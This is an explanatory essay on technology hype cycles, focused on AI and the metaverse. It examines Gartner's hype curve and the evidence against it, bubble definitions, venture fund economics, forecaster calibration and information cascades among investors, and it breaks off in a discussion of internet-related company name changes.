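# Hype cycles in AI: how investors and product leaders come to hold confident but wrong beliefs, and how to test them

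## What hype is and how new technology gets funded

Hype is the collective promotion of a technology's future that runs ahead of the evidence for it. It tends to come in waves, which people in the technology business call hype cycles, as expectations rise, fall and sometimes recover. Artificial intelligence is the largest current case. The metaverse, a shared virtual world in which people would work, shop and meet, came a few years earlier. It is a convenient place to begin because the date given in one prominent forecast about it has arrived.

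In February 2022 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2022) predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse. It expected people to have access from any device, including tablets, so the forecast did not depend on headset sales. The nearest thing to a mass-market metaverse, if it counts as one, is probably Roblox, a platform on which users build games and play each other's. It had 138 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, 9% fewer than a year earlier, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026). A quarter of the world's population is about two billion people, so the forecast would require about fifteen platforms of that size, with no users in common and every user staying for at least an hour. However, Gartner did not specify which people it meant, and the forecast could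 nearly hold for a narrower group. Roblox's chief executive, for example, puts daily use among Americans aged 13 to 17 at about 30%.

Facebook staked far more on the same idea. It renamed itself Meta in 2021, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the metaverse could reach a billion users (Outlook Business, *Why Is Meta Shutting 'Horizon Worlds VR'*). Horizon Worlds, its main virtual social space, never drew more than a few hundred thousand users a month, according to NDTV's *Meta To Shut Down Horizon Worlds Virtual Reality Platform By June*. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would withdraw Horizon Worlds from its headsets. About a day later it reversed the decision and kept the headset version with limited support. *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash* (Ahmad, 2026) puts the company's spending on its Reality Labs division since the renaming at $73 billion.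 The division's total losses were approaching $88 billion by the middle of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). Reality Labs also makes smart glasses, so not all of those losses came from virtual worlds.

Zuckerberg's view of the metaverse is an example of a thesis, which is an investor's or product leader's stated view of where a technology or market is going, used to justify spending. It is harder to check than Gartner's forecast because a claim that something *could* reach a billion users is very difficult to prove wrong. Meta's own retreat is better evidence about the thesis.

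### Hype, hype cycles and bubbles

Hype is collective, so one founder's exaggeration becomes hype only when other people take it up. The Academy of Management (2022), summarising research by Danielle Logue and Matthew Grimes on new ventures in impact investing, describes hype as a shared vision and promise for a market's future. Ventures that attach themselves to this vision get money and support early, but they also face higher expectations later, which can leave them less room to change course.

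Hype also goes beyond the available evidence, but that doesn't make it false. A product that does not exist yet has no track record, and some claims that initially lacked enough evidence have since come true. *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, a 2026 position paper, treats hype as more than exaggeration and ties it to funding, legitimacy and power. That is a fair account of what hype does, but a person deciding whether to spend money still needs to know how far the claim goes beyond the evidence.

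The phrase "hype cycle" is also the name of a chart that the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995. It plots expectations against time, and Gartner describes five phases. In the *Innovation Trigger*, an apparent breakthrough attracts publicity, often before there is a usable product. The *Peak of Inflated Expectations* brings some success stories and many failures. Interest falls in the *Trough of Disillusionment*, as trials disappoint and suppliers fail or merge. On the *Slope of Enlightenment*, the surviving suppliers release second and third versions, and more companies learn what the technology is good for. Mainstream adoption takes off on the *Plateau of Productivity*. The chart differs from the ordinary picture of boom and bust because its last two phases show a recovery. Real technologies may or may not follow the curve.

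A bubble is a period in which asset prices exceed what expected future income can justify. Economists split the price *P* into two parts:

*P* = *F* + *B*

Here *F* is the fundamental value, meaning the income an owner can expect, discounted because money later is worth less than money now. *B* is the rest of the price. Suppose a share will pay $5 a year indefinitely and investors want a 5% return. Its fundamental value is $100, so if it sells for $150, the bubble component is $50. Paying $150 can still be rational. A 5% return on $150 is $7.50. The dividend supplies $5 of that, and the buyer earns the rest if somebody else will pay $152.50 a year later. Theorists call this a rational bubble, and it lasts only while each buyer expects to sell at a still higher price.

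The difficulty is that nobody can observe *F*. When a company has hardly any sales, an estimate of its future income is a forecast about the technology, so anyone who calls the price a bubble is making a competing forecast. Definitions of a bubble also vary. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025) reviewed 122 papers from eleven research areas and found that the most common definition was a departure from the present value of expected cash flows, while others were based on how the price itself behaved. A price that soars and then collapses can be a bubble by the second kind of definition but not the first, if it was reasonable at each moment given what people then knew. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) applies several definitions to AI and concludes that none is sufficient alone.

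Hype differs from a bubble in that it concerns what people say and expect rather than what they pay. Bubbles involve hype, since buyers need some story about why the price will keep rising. But hype can fade slowly without a crash, or later evidence can support it. People can also hype things that have no market price, such as a project inside a large company.

### Who makes the promises and who chooses among them

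Founders and researchers make most of the promises, because they need money and staff before they have results. Investors and corporate buyers choose among those promises. Journalists and industry analysts pass them on to a wider public and usually amplify them. Pollock and Williams, innovation scholars at the University of Edinburgh, describe the dotcom boom of the late 1990s in roughly these terms, with charismatic entrepreneurs, excitable journalists and speculative investors, none of whom had to answer for claims that didn't come true.

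Since then, Pollock and Williams (2026) argue in *After Hype*, analyst firms have made hype more orderly and turned it into a business with its own products. Gartner's chart is one of these products, and the firm reserves the research behind it for paying clients. When claims about generative AI multiplied in 2024, analysts within months divided the field into areas such as autonomous coding and gave each its own adoption curve. Founders adapt to these divisions. Juvo, a financial technology company, got little attention from analysts when it offered people without full banking services a digital financial identity. After it started calling its offer "financial identity as a service," it won analysts' endorsement and a partnership with Mastercard. This is only one case, and Pollock and Williams chose it, but it suggests that a change of label can greatly affect a venture's prospects. An analyst's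 endorsement may therefore be weak evidence about the technology itself.

The roles also overlap. In its metaverse release, Gartner warned companies against investing heavily in any particular metaverse, advised product managers to "learn, explore and prepare" for one, and closed by advertising a webinar on metaverse opportunities. Readers could take caution or encouragement from the release, but the headline number was the part that spread easily.

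### How a venture capital fund works

Much of the money behind new technology companies comes from venture capital funds, which pool other people's money to buy shares in young firms. These funds are usually limited partnerships. A general partner manages the fund and passive limited partners supply the capital, according to Carta's *The anatomy of a modern fund structure*. The teaching slides *Structure of “Traditional” VC Partnerships* list state pension funds, wealthy individuals, and funds that invest in other funds among the limited partners. University endowments are also common limited partners. The manager calls for the limited partners' money as investments come up. The median contribution from managers themselves is 1.7% of the fund, according to Carta's *New data*.

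Fund managers earn a yearly management fee and a share of any profits, called carried interest, or carry. Dowd (2026), in *Five ways that fund economics differ between large and small VC funds*, found that the median manager still charges a yearly fee of 2% of the fund's size and takes 20% carry. Among funds above $100 million, the top tenth take 30% or more. Carry normally starts only after the limited partners have got back what they put in, as Holloway's *Carried Interest and Management Fees* explains.

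A hypothetical $100 million fund shows how the fee, the returns and the carry combine. Over a typical five-year investment period, the manager collects $10 million in fees (later fees are left out for simplicity). The manager invests the other $90 million in thirty companies, $3 million each. Twenty of them return nothing. Nine return what the fund paid, for a total of $27 million, and one returns sixty times its cost, or $180 million. The fund therefore ends with $207 million. The first $100 million goes back to the investors. Of the $107 million profit, the manager takes $21.4 million as carry and the investors keep $85.6 million.

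Without the one large success, the same fund would have turned $100 million into $27 million. A few investments produce most of a venture fund's gains, a pattern called the power law of returns. It affects how often an investor can be wrong and still make money, and how much to stake on any one forecast. Managers collect their fee whether or not their thesis is right, which helps explain why people keep defending it.

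The companies raise money in rounds, starting with a small seed round and followed by larger ones called Series A, Series B and so on. In each round, a company issues new shares at a price negotiated with investors. If they pay $10 million for a fifth of the company, the price implies that the company is worth $50 million, and earlier investors can revalue their shares to match. This can happen without anyone buying the product or selling a share on a public market. Funds keep money in reserve for later rounds of companies they already own, so a manager may be asked to back the same thesis several times, at rising prices, before customers have shown whether it is right.

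### What product leaders decide

A product leader, who may be a chief executive, chief technology officer or product manager, decides what a company builds, for whom, and when to stop. These decisions put staff time and the company's money at risk. That money belongs to the shareholders, which in a startup are largely venture funds investing on behalf of their limited partners.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had to decide whether to keep maintaining separate headset and phone versions of Horizon Worlds. According to Ahmad, Bosworth saw a much bigger audience on phones and put the effort there, while keeping the headset version running for existing users. Less visible decisions can cost as much. Mobilegamer.biz reports that Roblox spent money on safety and moderation tools that reduced engagement, and changed its recommendations to favour games that keep players over games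 that earn quickly. Its bookings fell 12% in a year, but the comparison was with an exceptional 2025, and the fall doesn't show whether the decisions were mistaken.

Corporate buyers face a similar problem. Gartner says its chart can help them decide whether to adopt a technology early, adopt it only if a cost-benefit analysis supports it, or wait for others to prove it. Each choice, including waiting, is a bet on a thesis about the technology.

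### Being wrong and being overconfident

A person can be wrong without having been overconfident. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the match between how confident people say they are and how often they turn out to be right. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. The misses don't show that the forecaster was overconfident, and too few of them would mean that the stated confidence had been too low.

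Suppose the manager of the invented fund gave each of the thirty companies about a one in thirty chance of a very large success. One company succeeded on that scale, so the manager judged well, even though the other twenty-nine fell short. A manager who gave each company an even chance would have expected fifteen such successes and been badly overconfident. Both managers could own the same portfolio and earn the same returns, so we could distinguish them only by the probabilities they stated. People who announce a thesis in public seldom state probabilities.

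Gartner forecast that a quarter of people "will" spend an hour a day in the metaverse, but gave no probability. If Gartner privately thought the chance was 10%, a miss was the most likely outcome. If it thought the chance was 90%, the miss counts against it, but only weakly, because events with a 90% chance still fail to happen one time in ten. Judging a forecaster's calibration requires a series of forecasts with stated probabilities.

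Doubters can be as poorly calibrated as enthusiasts. Someone who gives each of a series of new technologies a 1% chance of success, when one in ten succeeds, is too pessimistic, but may well have a better reputation for prudence than an enthusiast.

Backing something that fails (an error of commission) and passing on something that succeeds (an error of omission) also differ in cost. Fenn's hype cycle chart began as a warning to companies not to adopt too early, but *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of *After Hype*, quotes Fenn as thinking that the serious threats to a company's survival probably come when it does not "move soon enough." In the invented fund, each of the twenty failures lost $3 million, the most it could lose, while turning down the one success would have meant missing $177 million in gains. A large company with a single expensive project, as Meta had,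 is closer to the opposite position, where backing a failure costs more than missing a success.

Any assessment of an investor's judgement has to count both kinds of error. An investor can avoid errors of commission by refusing every proposal, or errors of omission by accepting every one, without showing any ability to tell good proposals from bad. Failed investments appear in a fund's accounts, but there is a record of a rejected proposal only if somebody wrote down the refusal and the reasons for it.

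## Whether technologies follow the hype curve

The available evidence suggests that most technologies do not follow Gartner's hype curve, which recovers after the Trough of Disillusionment, and that most of those that fall into the trough do not recover. An investor who gives up on a technology because it has disappointed people may still miss a good investment, but this mistake is probably less common than it would be if technologies followed the curve.

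### Where the chart came from

Howard Fosdick, a computing consultant, published an earlier version of the idea in a trade magazine article, *The Sociology of Technology Adoption* (1992). The article presented two curves to managers of company computer departments. One showed how useful a technology was to them over time, and the other showed its publicity, which Fosdick proposed to measure by counting articles, conferences, advertisements and the like. Publicity came before usefulness. For example, IBM's database software DB2 got most of its attention between 1983 and 1985 but became usable only in 1987. By 1990 it led its market, and the press had turned to other subjects. Fosdick acknowledged that the article could not verify the curves with numbers.

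Jackie Fenn's chart followed in 1995. Fenn told Pollock and Williams, for *After Hype*, that the stage names came partly from John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*. Fosdick later wrote that Gartner had adopted the hype curve, "often without crediting me." *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), Gartner's explanation of its method, credits "Howard Fosdick and others" in one sentence with noticing that hype precedes maturity. Fosdick does seem to have published that observation first, but in Fosdick's version publicity dies down as use grows, so the recovery is Fenn's addition.

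The recovery comes from putting two curves together. Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, describes the chart as a bell-shaped curve of hype combined with an S-shaped curve of maturity. If we write *H*(*t*) for hype and *M*(*t*) for maturity at time *t*, the height of the line is roughly

*E*(*t*) = *H*(*t*) + *M*(*t*)

The curve falls when hype drops faster than maturity rises, and it recovers only if maturity then rises enough. The familiar shape is therefore one of several possibilities, since a technology that improves quickly may have no trough and one that never improves has no recovery. Which shape occurs depends on how fast the technology will improve, which nobody knows at the time.

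### How Gartner places technologies and what it sells

Each technology is a dot on the chart, and usually one analyst is responsible for it. Pollock and Williams interviewed Gartner analysts, who said they draw on financial forecasts, briefings from vendors, conversations with clients, press coverage and Google Trends. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* adds stock market activity to the list. The analysts then argue about where the dots should go. One said that 50 or 60 people typically debate a chart, and that the number could reach 400 for some charts. Another called the final placement a "judgment call," whereas Gartner tells customers that the chart is "an objective map."

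Arguing with colleagues probably corrects some individual enthusiasm. Experienced analysts said that newer ones tend to move their dots forward every year, whether or not anything has changed. But some of the rules the analysts described have little to do with accuracy. One said that a technology now stays on a chart for at most three years, to make room for new ones. Another said that "we never go backwards," because that would mean admitting a mistake. However, Gartner moved edge AI, which runs on local devices instead of in distant data centres, forward in 2023 and back in 2024.

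Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* (2025) advertises more than 130 of these charts. One full report costs $7,500, according to WHYY's *Believe the hype*. A Gartner analyst told WHYY that most buyers are entrepreneurs, large companies and perhaps hedge funds. The chart also helps Gartner sell continuing advice. Analysts sort clients into aggressive, moderate and conservative adopters and advise each group differently, so the same position on the chart can lead one company to buy and another to wait.

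### What the tests found

The investor Michael Mullany looked for a review of how Gartner's old charts had turned out, found nothing useful, and wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Gartner's predictions held up "Not that well", according to a summary from his firm, Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*. Of the technologies on the 1995 chart, object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, has become so common that people hardly notice it, emergent computing has disappeared from public view, and speech recognition, which looked almost ready, took decades longer to mature. Mullany found that few technologies passed through an identifiable hype cycle over the twenty years, and that the charts missed the early stages of most of the important technologies adopted since 2000.

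The Economist, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), extended this work using Gartner's placements of technologies on the hype curve and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement, then despondency, and finally widespread adoption. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again.

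If both figures describe the same technologies, then roughly twenty out of a hundred complete the curve. Those twenty are the four in ten that recover from the trough, so about fifty must enter it, and thirty of them never recover. The other fifty take some different path, such as growing steadily without a bust.

These numbers are approximate, and some technologies that look dead may still recover. Gartner's Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that a cycle can last from 10 to 30 years. The three-year limit also makes it harder to trace what happened to a technology after it left the chart. A longer study might find more recoveries, but it would have to find a great many to show that most technologies follow the full curve.

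In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. These inconsistencies are a reason for caution about any count that relies on Gartner's placements of technologies on the curve, including The Economist's, but they cannot show what happened to the technologies themselves.

Some research is more favourable to the chart. Truong scored the sentiment of tweets about generative AI over time and presents the study as validating the curve. The study appeared less than two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, which is early to observe a lasting plateau, and tweets measure mood more than adoption. Truong also cites *Picking the ICT technology winners*, in which Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen analysed 151 technologies, as showing that most technologies pass through all five stages.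 Their data came from Gartner's charts for 2008 to 2017. Those charts can only place technologies on the curve, so they cannot independently show that technologies follow it.

### Why the curve looks more reliable than it is

Judging the hype curve by the successes we remember is survivorship bias. People who defend the curve often point to railways and the internet, which both boomed and crashed, and the booms paid for track or cable that later became very useful. These examples come to mind easily because we still use the results. Fewer people remember the excitement about carbon nanotubes, or the idea that every home would have a 3D printer. The Economist lists both among technologies that have not come back.

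The writer David Gerard makes this criticism, and adds that by 2018 Gartner had a category for technologies that become "obsolete before plateau." Gartner had allowed for failure much earlier. Linden and Fenn described "extinct" technologies that a competitor overtakes, "ghost" technologies that work but find too little demand, and "phoenix" technologies that go through enthusiasm and disappointment repeatedly. They also described "fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, which skip the peak and the trough. These categories make the theory more realistic than the curve alone, but they also make it hard to think of a history that would count against it, because a technology can skip the trough, never leave it or keep returning to it.

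The meaning of the vertical axis is also unclear. It was labeled "visibility" in 2003, but later versions show expectations. Linden and Fenn explain that a technology's position depends mainly on hype at first, and more on maturity, performance and adoption later, so the left and right sides of the curve measure different things. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that generative AI had entered the trough on Gartner's 2025 chart. In the same year, Gartner described "continued, steady investment in and adoption of AI." Corporate enthusiasm for generative AI may have cooled, but anyone measuring expectations by total AI spending would have seen no trough.

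People can often assign the stages only in hindsight. In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed video on demand among the ghost technologies, which had "failed to deliver on their promises." Streaming has since made it an ordinary way to watch television. They said that ghosts could re-emerge, so they were not strictly wrong. But the same list included internet terminals, simple machines for getting online, which largely disappeared. A reader in 2003 could not have used the label to tell which would recover.

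### Why "it is only in the trough" cannot support an investment

Someone who says a struggling technology is in the trough is assuming it will recover, because a trough is a low point followed by a rise. An investor needs some reason to expect that recovery. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* is more careful and says only that a technology "might actually reach" the plateau.

Even when a technology recovers, the companies selling it may not. The Economist counts 135 big dotcom companies that failed after the market crashed in 2000. One of them was pets.com, although many people now buy pet food online. The recovery can also take longer than an investor can wait. AI went through "winters" of low funding and interest in the 1970s and 1990s. An investor who correctly called the first winter a trough would still have waited decades for the recovery.

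Suppose an investor is considering a company whose technology has fallen out of favour. On The Economist's figures, the technology has about a 40% chance of recovering. Say that the company has a 25% chance of surviving to profit if it does, and is worth nothing otherwise. The chance that the investment pays off is

0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

The investor needs a payoff of ten times the stake to break even on average. If the wait is ten years and the investor wants a 10% annual return, the payoff has to be about 26 times the stake. Only the 40% figure comes from data. A set of past cases closer to the company's own technology could give quite different odds.

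Such an investment can still make sense if the price is low enough. Linden and Fenn note that shares in these companies are fairly cheap during the trough, which may attract later-stage investors. But the argument then depends on the price and the company's chances, and the investor has to estimate both rather than infer them from the position on the chart.

The phrase also makes a thesis hard to disprove. We would expect falling sales and supplier failures in the trough, so bad news seems to confirm the thesis. A founder who relies on the phrase should say what result, by what date, would show that the technology is not coming back. Doubters can misuse the chart too. Cloud computing and social media grew without a general bust, so "it is at the peak" is a poor reason to refuse an investment.

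### Whether the chart describes spending or influences it

Fenn told Pollock and Williams that the chart is "a mirror held up to reality," and that booms and busts are as old as history, citing tulips and railways as examples. Linden and Fenn expect the pattern because people react to technologies the same way even as the technologies change. Fenn also mentions a colleague who used the chart in 1999 to predict the dotcom bust.

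These are fair reasons to expect excitement followed by disappointment, but weaker reasons to expect a recovery. The Dutch tulip boom of the 1630s ended in a crash, and tulips did not later transform the economy. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a computer model in which expectations, media attention and technical progress affect one another. In early simulations, expectations overshoot, which is one way the pattern could arise. But a simulation cannot show how often it does, and the abstract calls the empirical evidence "mixed."

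Pollock and Williams argue that Gartner's chart also influences the market it describes. Analysts told them that vendors sometimes change their plans to suit it, and that big American banks had used it to decide how to spend their innovation budgets. One analyst recalled clients who bought a technology early because Gartner had said it would advance at a certain speed, but then could not use it. If companies cut spending on a technology because Gartner has placed it in the trough, the chart helps cause the fall. A later match between the chart and actual spending would then be weak evidence that technologies follow the curve on their own.

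The size of this effect is unknown. Most of the evidence comes from Gartner's analysts, who may overestimate their own importance, and Pollock and Williams say they have not yet studied the buyers extensively. The effect can't be overwhelming, given how many technologies depart from the curve.

### What the chart can be used for

Linden and Fenn recommend the chart mainly for teaching. They suggest that a company's technology planners use it to explain why their advice differs from what colleagues are reading in the press. They say that scorecards and other methods that rate options against each other work better for choosing between technologies. Their advice seems right. The chart is a useful reminder not to buy something because everyone is excited about it, or drop it because everyone is disappointed. An investor cannot use it to predict whether a particular technology will recover, how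 long that will take, or which companies will benefit.

Gartner's dated forecasts are easier to check than the dots that mark each technology's position on its hype curve. Gartner (2026) expects that by the end of 2027 companies will cancel more than 40% of their projects with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Someone could test this forecast by counting the cancellations, but only if Gartner defines what qualifies as one.

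Gartner's old charts may be more useful than its new ones, because a reader can count how many of the listed technologies succeeded. Each chart records what a well-informed firm thought important at the time, including many technologies that people have since forgotten. The lists are incomplete, however. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that Gartner had at first dismissed the smartphone and left it off the chart.

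## How investors come to share a belief without sharing evidence

Ten investors who back the same company may know very little about it. Each could have reasoned sensibly from what the others did, and the group could still be relying on what the first one or two found. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out a simple model of how this can happen even when nobody is foolish or afraid of looking foolish. In an information cascade, people who decide one after another rationally copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence.

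### How a cascade starts

Suppose investors consider a company one after another. The company is equally likely to be good or bad, and a $50 stake pays $100 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Each investor privately researches the company and reaches a verdict that is right 70% of the time. Investors see whether earlier ones invested, but not what they found. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin.

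The first investor has only a private verdict and follows it, so the second can work out what the first one found. If the second investor's verdict agrees, the choice is easy. If it disagrees, the two verdicts cancel out and the second investor flips a coin. For a company that is in fact good, the possibilities are:

| First verdict | Second verdict | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Both invest |
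| Favourable | Unfavourable | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | First invests, second flips a coin |
| Unfavourable | Favourable | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | First declines, second flips a coin |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Both decline |

Half of the coin flips produce agreement, so the chances after two investors are:

Both invest: 0.49 + 0.105 = 0.595

Both decline: 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195

They split: 0.105 + 0.105 = 0.21

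Now a third investor, whose own verdict is unfavourable, sees that the first two invested. If the company is bad, the figures are reversed, and two investments have a probability of only 0.195. The chance that the company is good is therefore

(0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) ≈ 0.57

The third investor should invest whether the verdict is favourable or unfavourable, so the fourth investor learns nothing new from that choice. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is every later investor. If the first two make different choices, those choices cancel out and the third investor is in the same position as the first. After ten investors, the chance that no cascade has started is about 1 in 2,450.

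Two early refusals can start a cascade in the same way and leave a good company without funding. About one in four of the cascades that start go the wrong way (0.195 / 0.79). If private verdicts are right only 60% of the time, which may be more realistic for a company without a product, more than one in three cascades go the wrong way.

### How much evidence the agreement contains

If ten investors had each judged the company alone and all ten had invested, the odds that it was good would be (0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. In a cascade, the same ten investments give odds of 0.595 / 0.195, or about 3 to 1. The last eight investors add no evidence, and the second adds less than an independent judgment would, because that investor may have flipped a coin.

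An investor who decides late in the line is right about 75% of the time, only slightly better than the 70% they would get by judging alone. If ten investors shared their findings and followed the majority, they would be right about 90% of the time.

When a respected expert invests first, later investors may have less evidence to go on. Suppose the first investor is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%. The second should always defer to the first, and so should everyone later, so the whole group relies on one verdict and is right 71% of the time. If the first investor is instead right 69% of the time, the second will trust their own research. The third can then infer both earlier verdicts, combine them with their own, and be right about 78% of the time.

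### Why one public fact can end a cascade

A cascade of a thousand investors contains no more evidence than a cascade of ten, so it does not become harder to break as it grows. Suppose ten investors have backed a company when news arrives that a customer has cancelled. Suppose also that such news correctly indicates whether a company is good only 60% of the time, which makes it weaker evidence than one investor's research. The chance that the company is good falls from 75% to 67%. An eleventh investor whose own research is unfavourable now estimates that chance at 47% and declines, while one whose research is favourable still invests. Investors' choices depend on their private evidence again, and doubts that the cascade had hidden begin to show. An outsider may think that confidence collapsed over something trivial.

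Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example of a broken cascade from a village in New Mexico, where a hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers using it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. But the growers may simply have learned from eating the corn, and it is hard to tell which happened from adoption figures.

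Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all human intellectual work, extend into an undefined future and are nearly impossible to verify now. That is a fair criticism of the grandest claims about transforming civilisation. But people can test what a particular AI system does today and measure a company's sales, whatever its founders say about the distant future.

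### Where the model fits venture capital badly

Every investor in the model pays the same price, but in practice a company usually becomes more expensive as it attracts investors. If the price rose to $75 after the first two investments, to match the 75% chance of success, a third investor with an unfavourable verdict would value the stake at $57 and decline. Investors' choices would again reveal their evidence, and the cascade would not start. Romano raises this objection in *Informational cascades in financial economics* and notes that theorists have still found ways for cascades to arise in financial markets. The objection is weaker for a startup than for a listed company, because a startup's price changes mainly when it raises a round. It is weaker still for the decision about which market to enter, because that decision has no quoted price.

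The model also allows only two choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the right one. An investor who usually invests $3 million but puts only $500,000 into a company reveals some doubt if others learn the amount.

Another difference probably makes false optimism more common. Everyone in the model sees both investments and refusals, but real companies announce their investments and seldom mention the refusals.

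### Promises that become requirements

Investors also influence one another through the work that a promise prompts. The innovation scholar Harro van Lente described this in 1993 as a promise-requirement cycle. Someone makes a general promise about a technology, and it attracts interest. Funders, users and regulators turn the promise into specific requirements, which developers work to meet. People then judge progress against those requirements and strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise before the cycle starts again.

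If a founder promises that drones will soon deliver most parcels, a battery maker might set a target for weight, a regulator might draft rules for low flights, and a retailer might start a trial. An investor arriving a year later may take these as three independent signs that drone delivery is coming, when all three are responses to the same promise. Setting the battery target adds no new evidence, though hitting it would.

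These people can make the belief come true, whereas investors in the cascade model copy each other about a company that is good or bad from the start. A battery that meets its target makes drone delivery more feasible, and it might not have existed without the promise. Shared belief may therefore help a technology that needs many organisations to act together, even when nobody had good evidence at the beginning.

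### Funding rounds and hot markets

A large funding round is public, but few people have seen the evidence behind it. The lead investor may have read contracts and spoken to customers, while outsiders learn the amount and some of the investors' names. *The Non-consensus Entrepreneur* (2017), by Elizabeth Pontikes and William Barnett, examined how software companies responded to such events. The study covered 4,566 startups in 456 market categories over 13 years, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Pontikes and Barnett used software to read thousands of press releases from 1990 to 2002, and tracked which markets each company said it was in.

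*When to Be a Nonconformist Entrepreneur* (Pontikes and Barnett, 2014), an earlier version of the research, reports that entries into a market triggered more entries, and that interest in a market fell when companies left. Companies were especially likely to enter markets that had recently attracted venture capital, and venture capitalists also followed one another. Companies that entered during a funding boom were more likely to leave the market later, and those that raised money during a boom were unlikely to go public. Startups that entered a market where others had gone bankrupt were more likely to survive.

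Pontikes and Barnett attribute the difference to scrutiny. In a passage quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Advantages of Entering a Not-So-Hot Market*, they say that colleagues and outsiders question anyone who enters an unfashionable market, which keeps out weak plans. That is plausible, but hot markets also contain more competitors, and the data end soon after the dotcom crash, when few technology companies could go public. The companies that did well in unpopular markets may also have been better to begin with, so the results don't show that a founder can improve a weak company by moving it to one. The findings are a reason for investors to treat a recent burst of funding as poor evidence that the next company in the same market will succeed.

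### Which innovations produced bubbles

In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Goldfarb and Kirsch examined 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, whether or not investors had speculated on them. A study of bubbles alone cannot show what causes them, because the same conditions may be just as common when no bubble forms. Goldfarb and Kirsch read newspapers from the time, collected share prices where they could, and then tested their explanation on 30 more recent technologies. They identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely.

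One factor is uncertainty, especially about who will make money. In the early 1920s, department stores broadcast radio programmes to attract shoppers, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) broadcast them to sell radio sets. Nobody knew whether the profits would come from broadcasting or from equipment, so investors could find a story in which either made money. RCA's shares rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, and sold for $15 in 1932.

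People also cannot easily speculate on a technology unless there are publicly traded pure-play companies, meaning companies whose fortunes depend closely on that one technology. Narratives then align investors' beliefs, often after a striking event. Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic preceded 127 share offerings by airlines and aircraft-related companies. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no comparable event or set of plausible business stories for the laser, which had no boom and bust. They also found no speculation in insulin, despite its dramatic effect on children's health.

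The last condition is an influx of novices, who are more likely to rely on what others tell them. Professionals can be novices too. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s, and recent entrants made 40% by 2000.

Electric arc lighting is the best illustration, because the same technology had different results in two cities. In Cleveland, the inventor Charles Brush raised money from wealthy local businessmen, whose shares rarely changed hands. In London, the stock exchange listed small companies and settled trades every two weeks, so people could buy shares they could not afford and hope to sell them before paying. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May, shares in the company that held the British rights to Brush's system lost £600,000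 in value in three days. Investors in both cities were uncertain about the same invention, so the comparison suggests that access to the market mattered, although Cleveland and London differed in many other ways.

The evidence about novices and narratives is weaker than it looks, because Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if it came with many new investors and an identifiable narrative. Their bubbles therefore have both partly by definition. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, which covers 51 innovations, avoids this problem by defining a bubble as a rapid rise and fall in share prices, though that can include reasonable bets that went badly. In the model in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2006), share prices rise and fall as investors learn how productive a new technology is. At first the risk is limited to a few companies, but if the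 technology spreads, the risk affects the whole economy and becomes harder to diversify away, which lowers prices. Investors can't predict these "bubbles", though they can see them in hindsight. A crash therefore doesn't prove that investors had been copying one another.

Goldfarb and Kirsch also discuss technologies that met their conditions for a bubble but didn't have one. Their explanation is more useful for spotting the risk of a bubble than for timing one. In *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, a 2019 Maryland Today interview, Goldfarb said a bubble was forming in machine learning, but investment in the field kept growing for years afterwards.

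### What a label is worth

If investors rely on shared stories, a company may gain simply by attaching itself to one. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that changed to internet-related names during the dotcom boom. Their shares earned abnormal returns (returns beyond those normally expected) of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The effect was similar whatever a company's involvement with the internet, and the study found no later decline that cancelled it.

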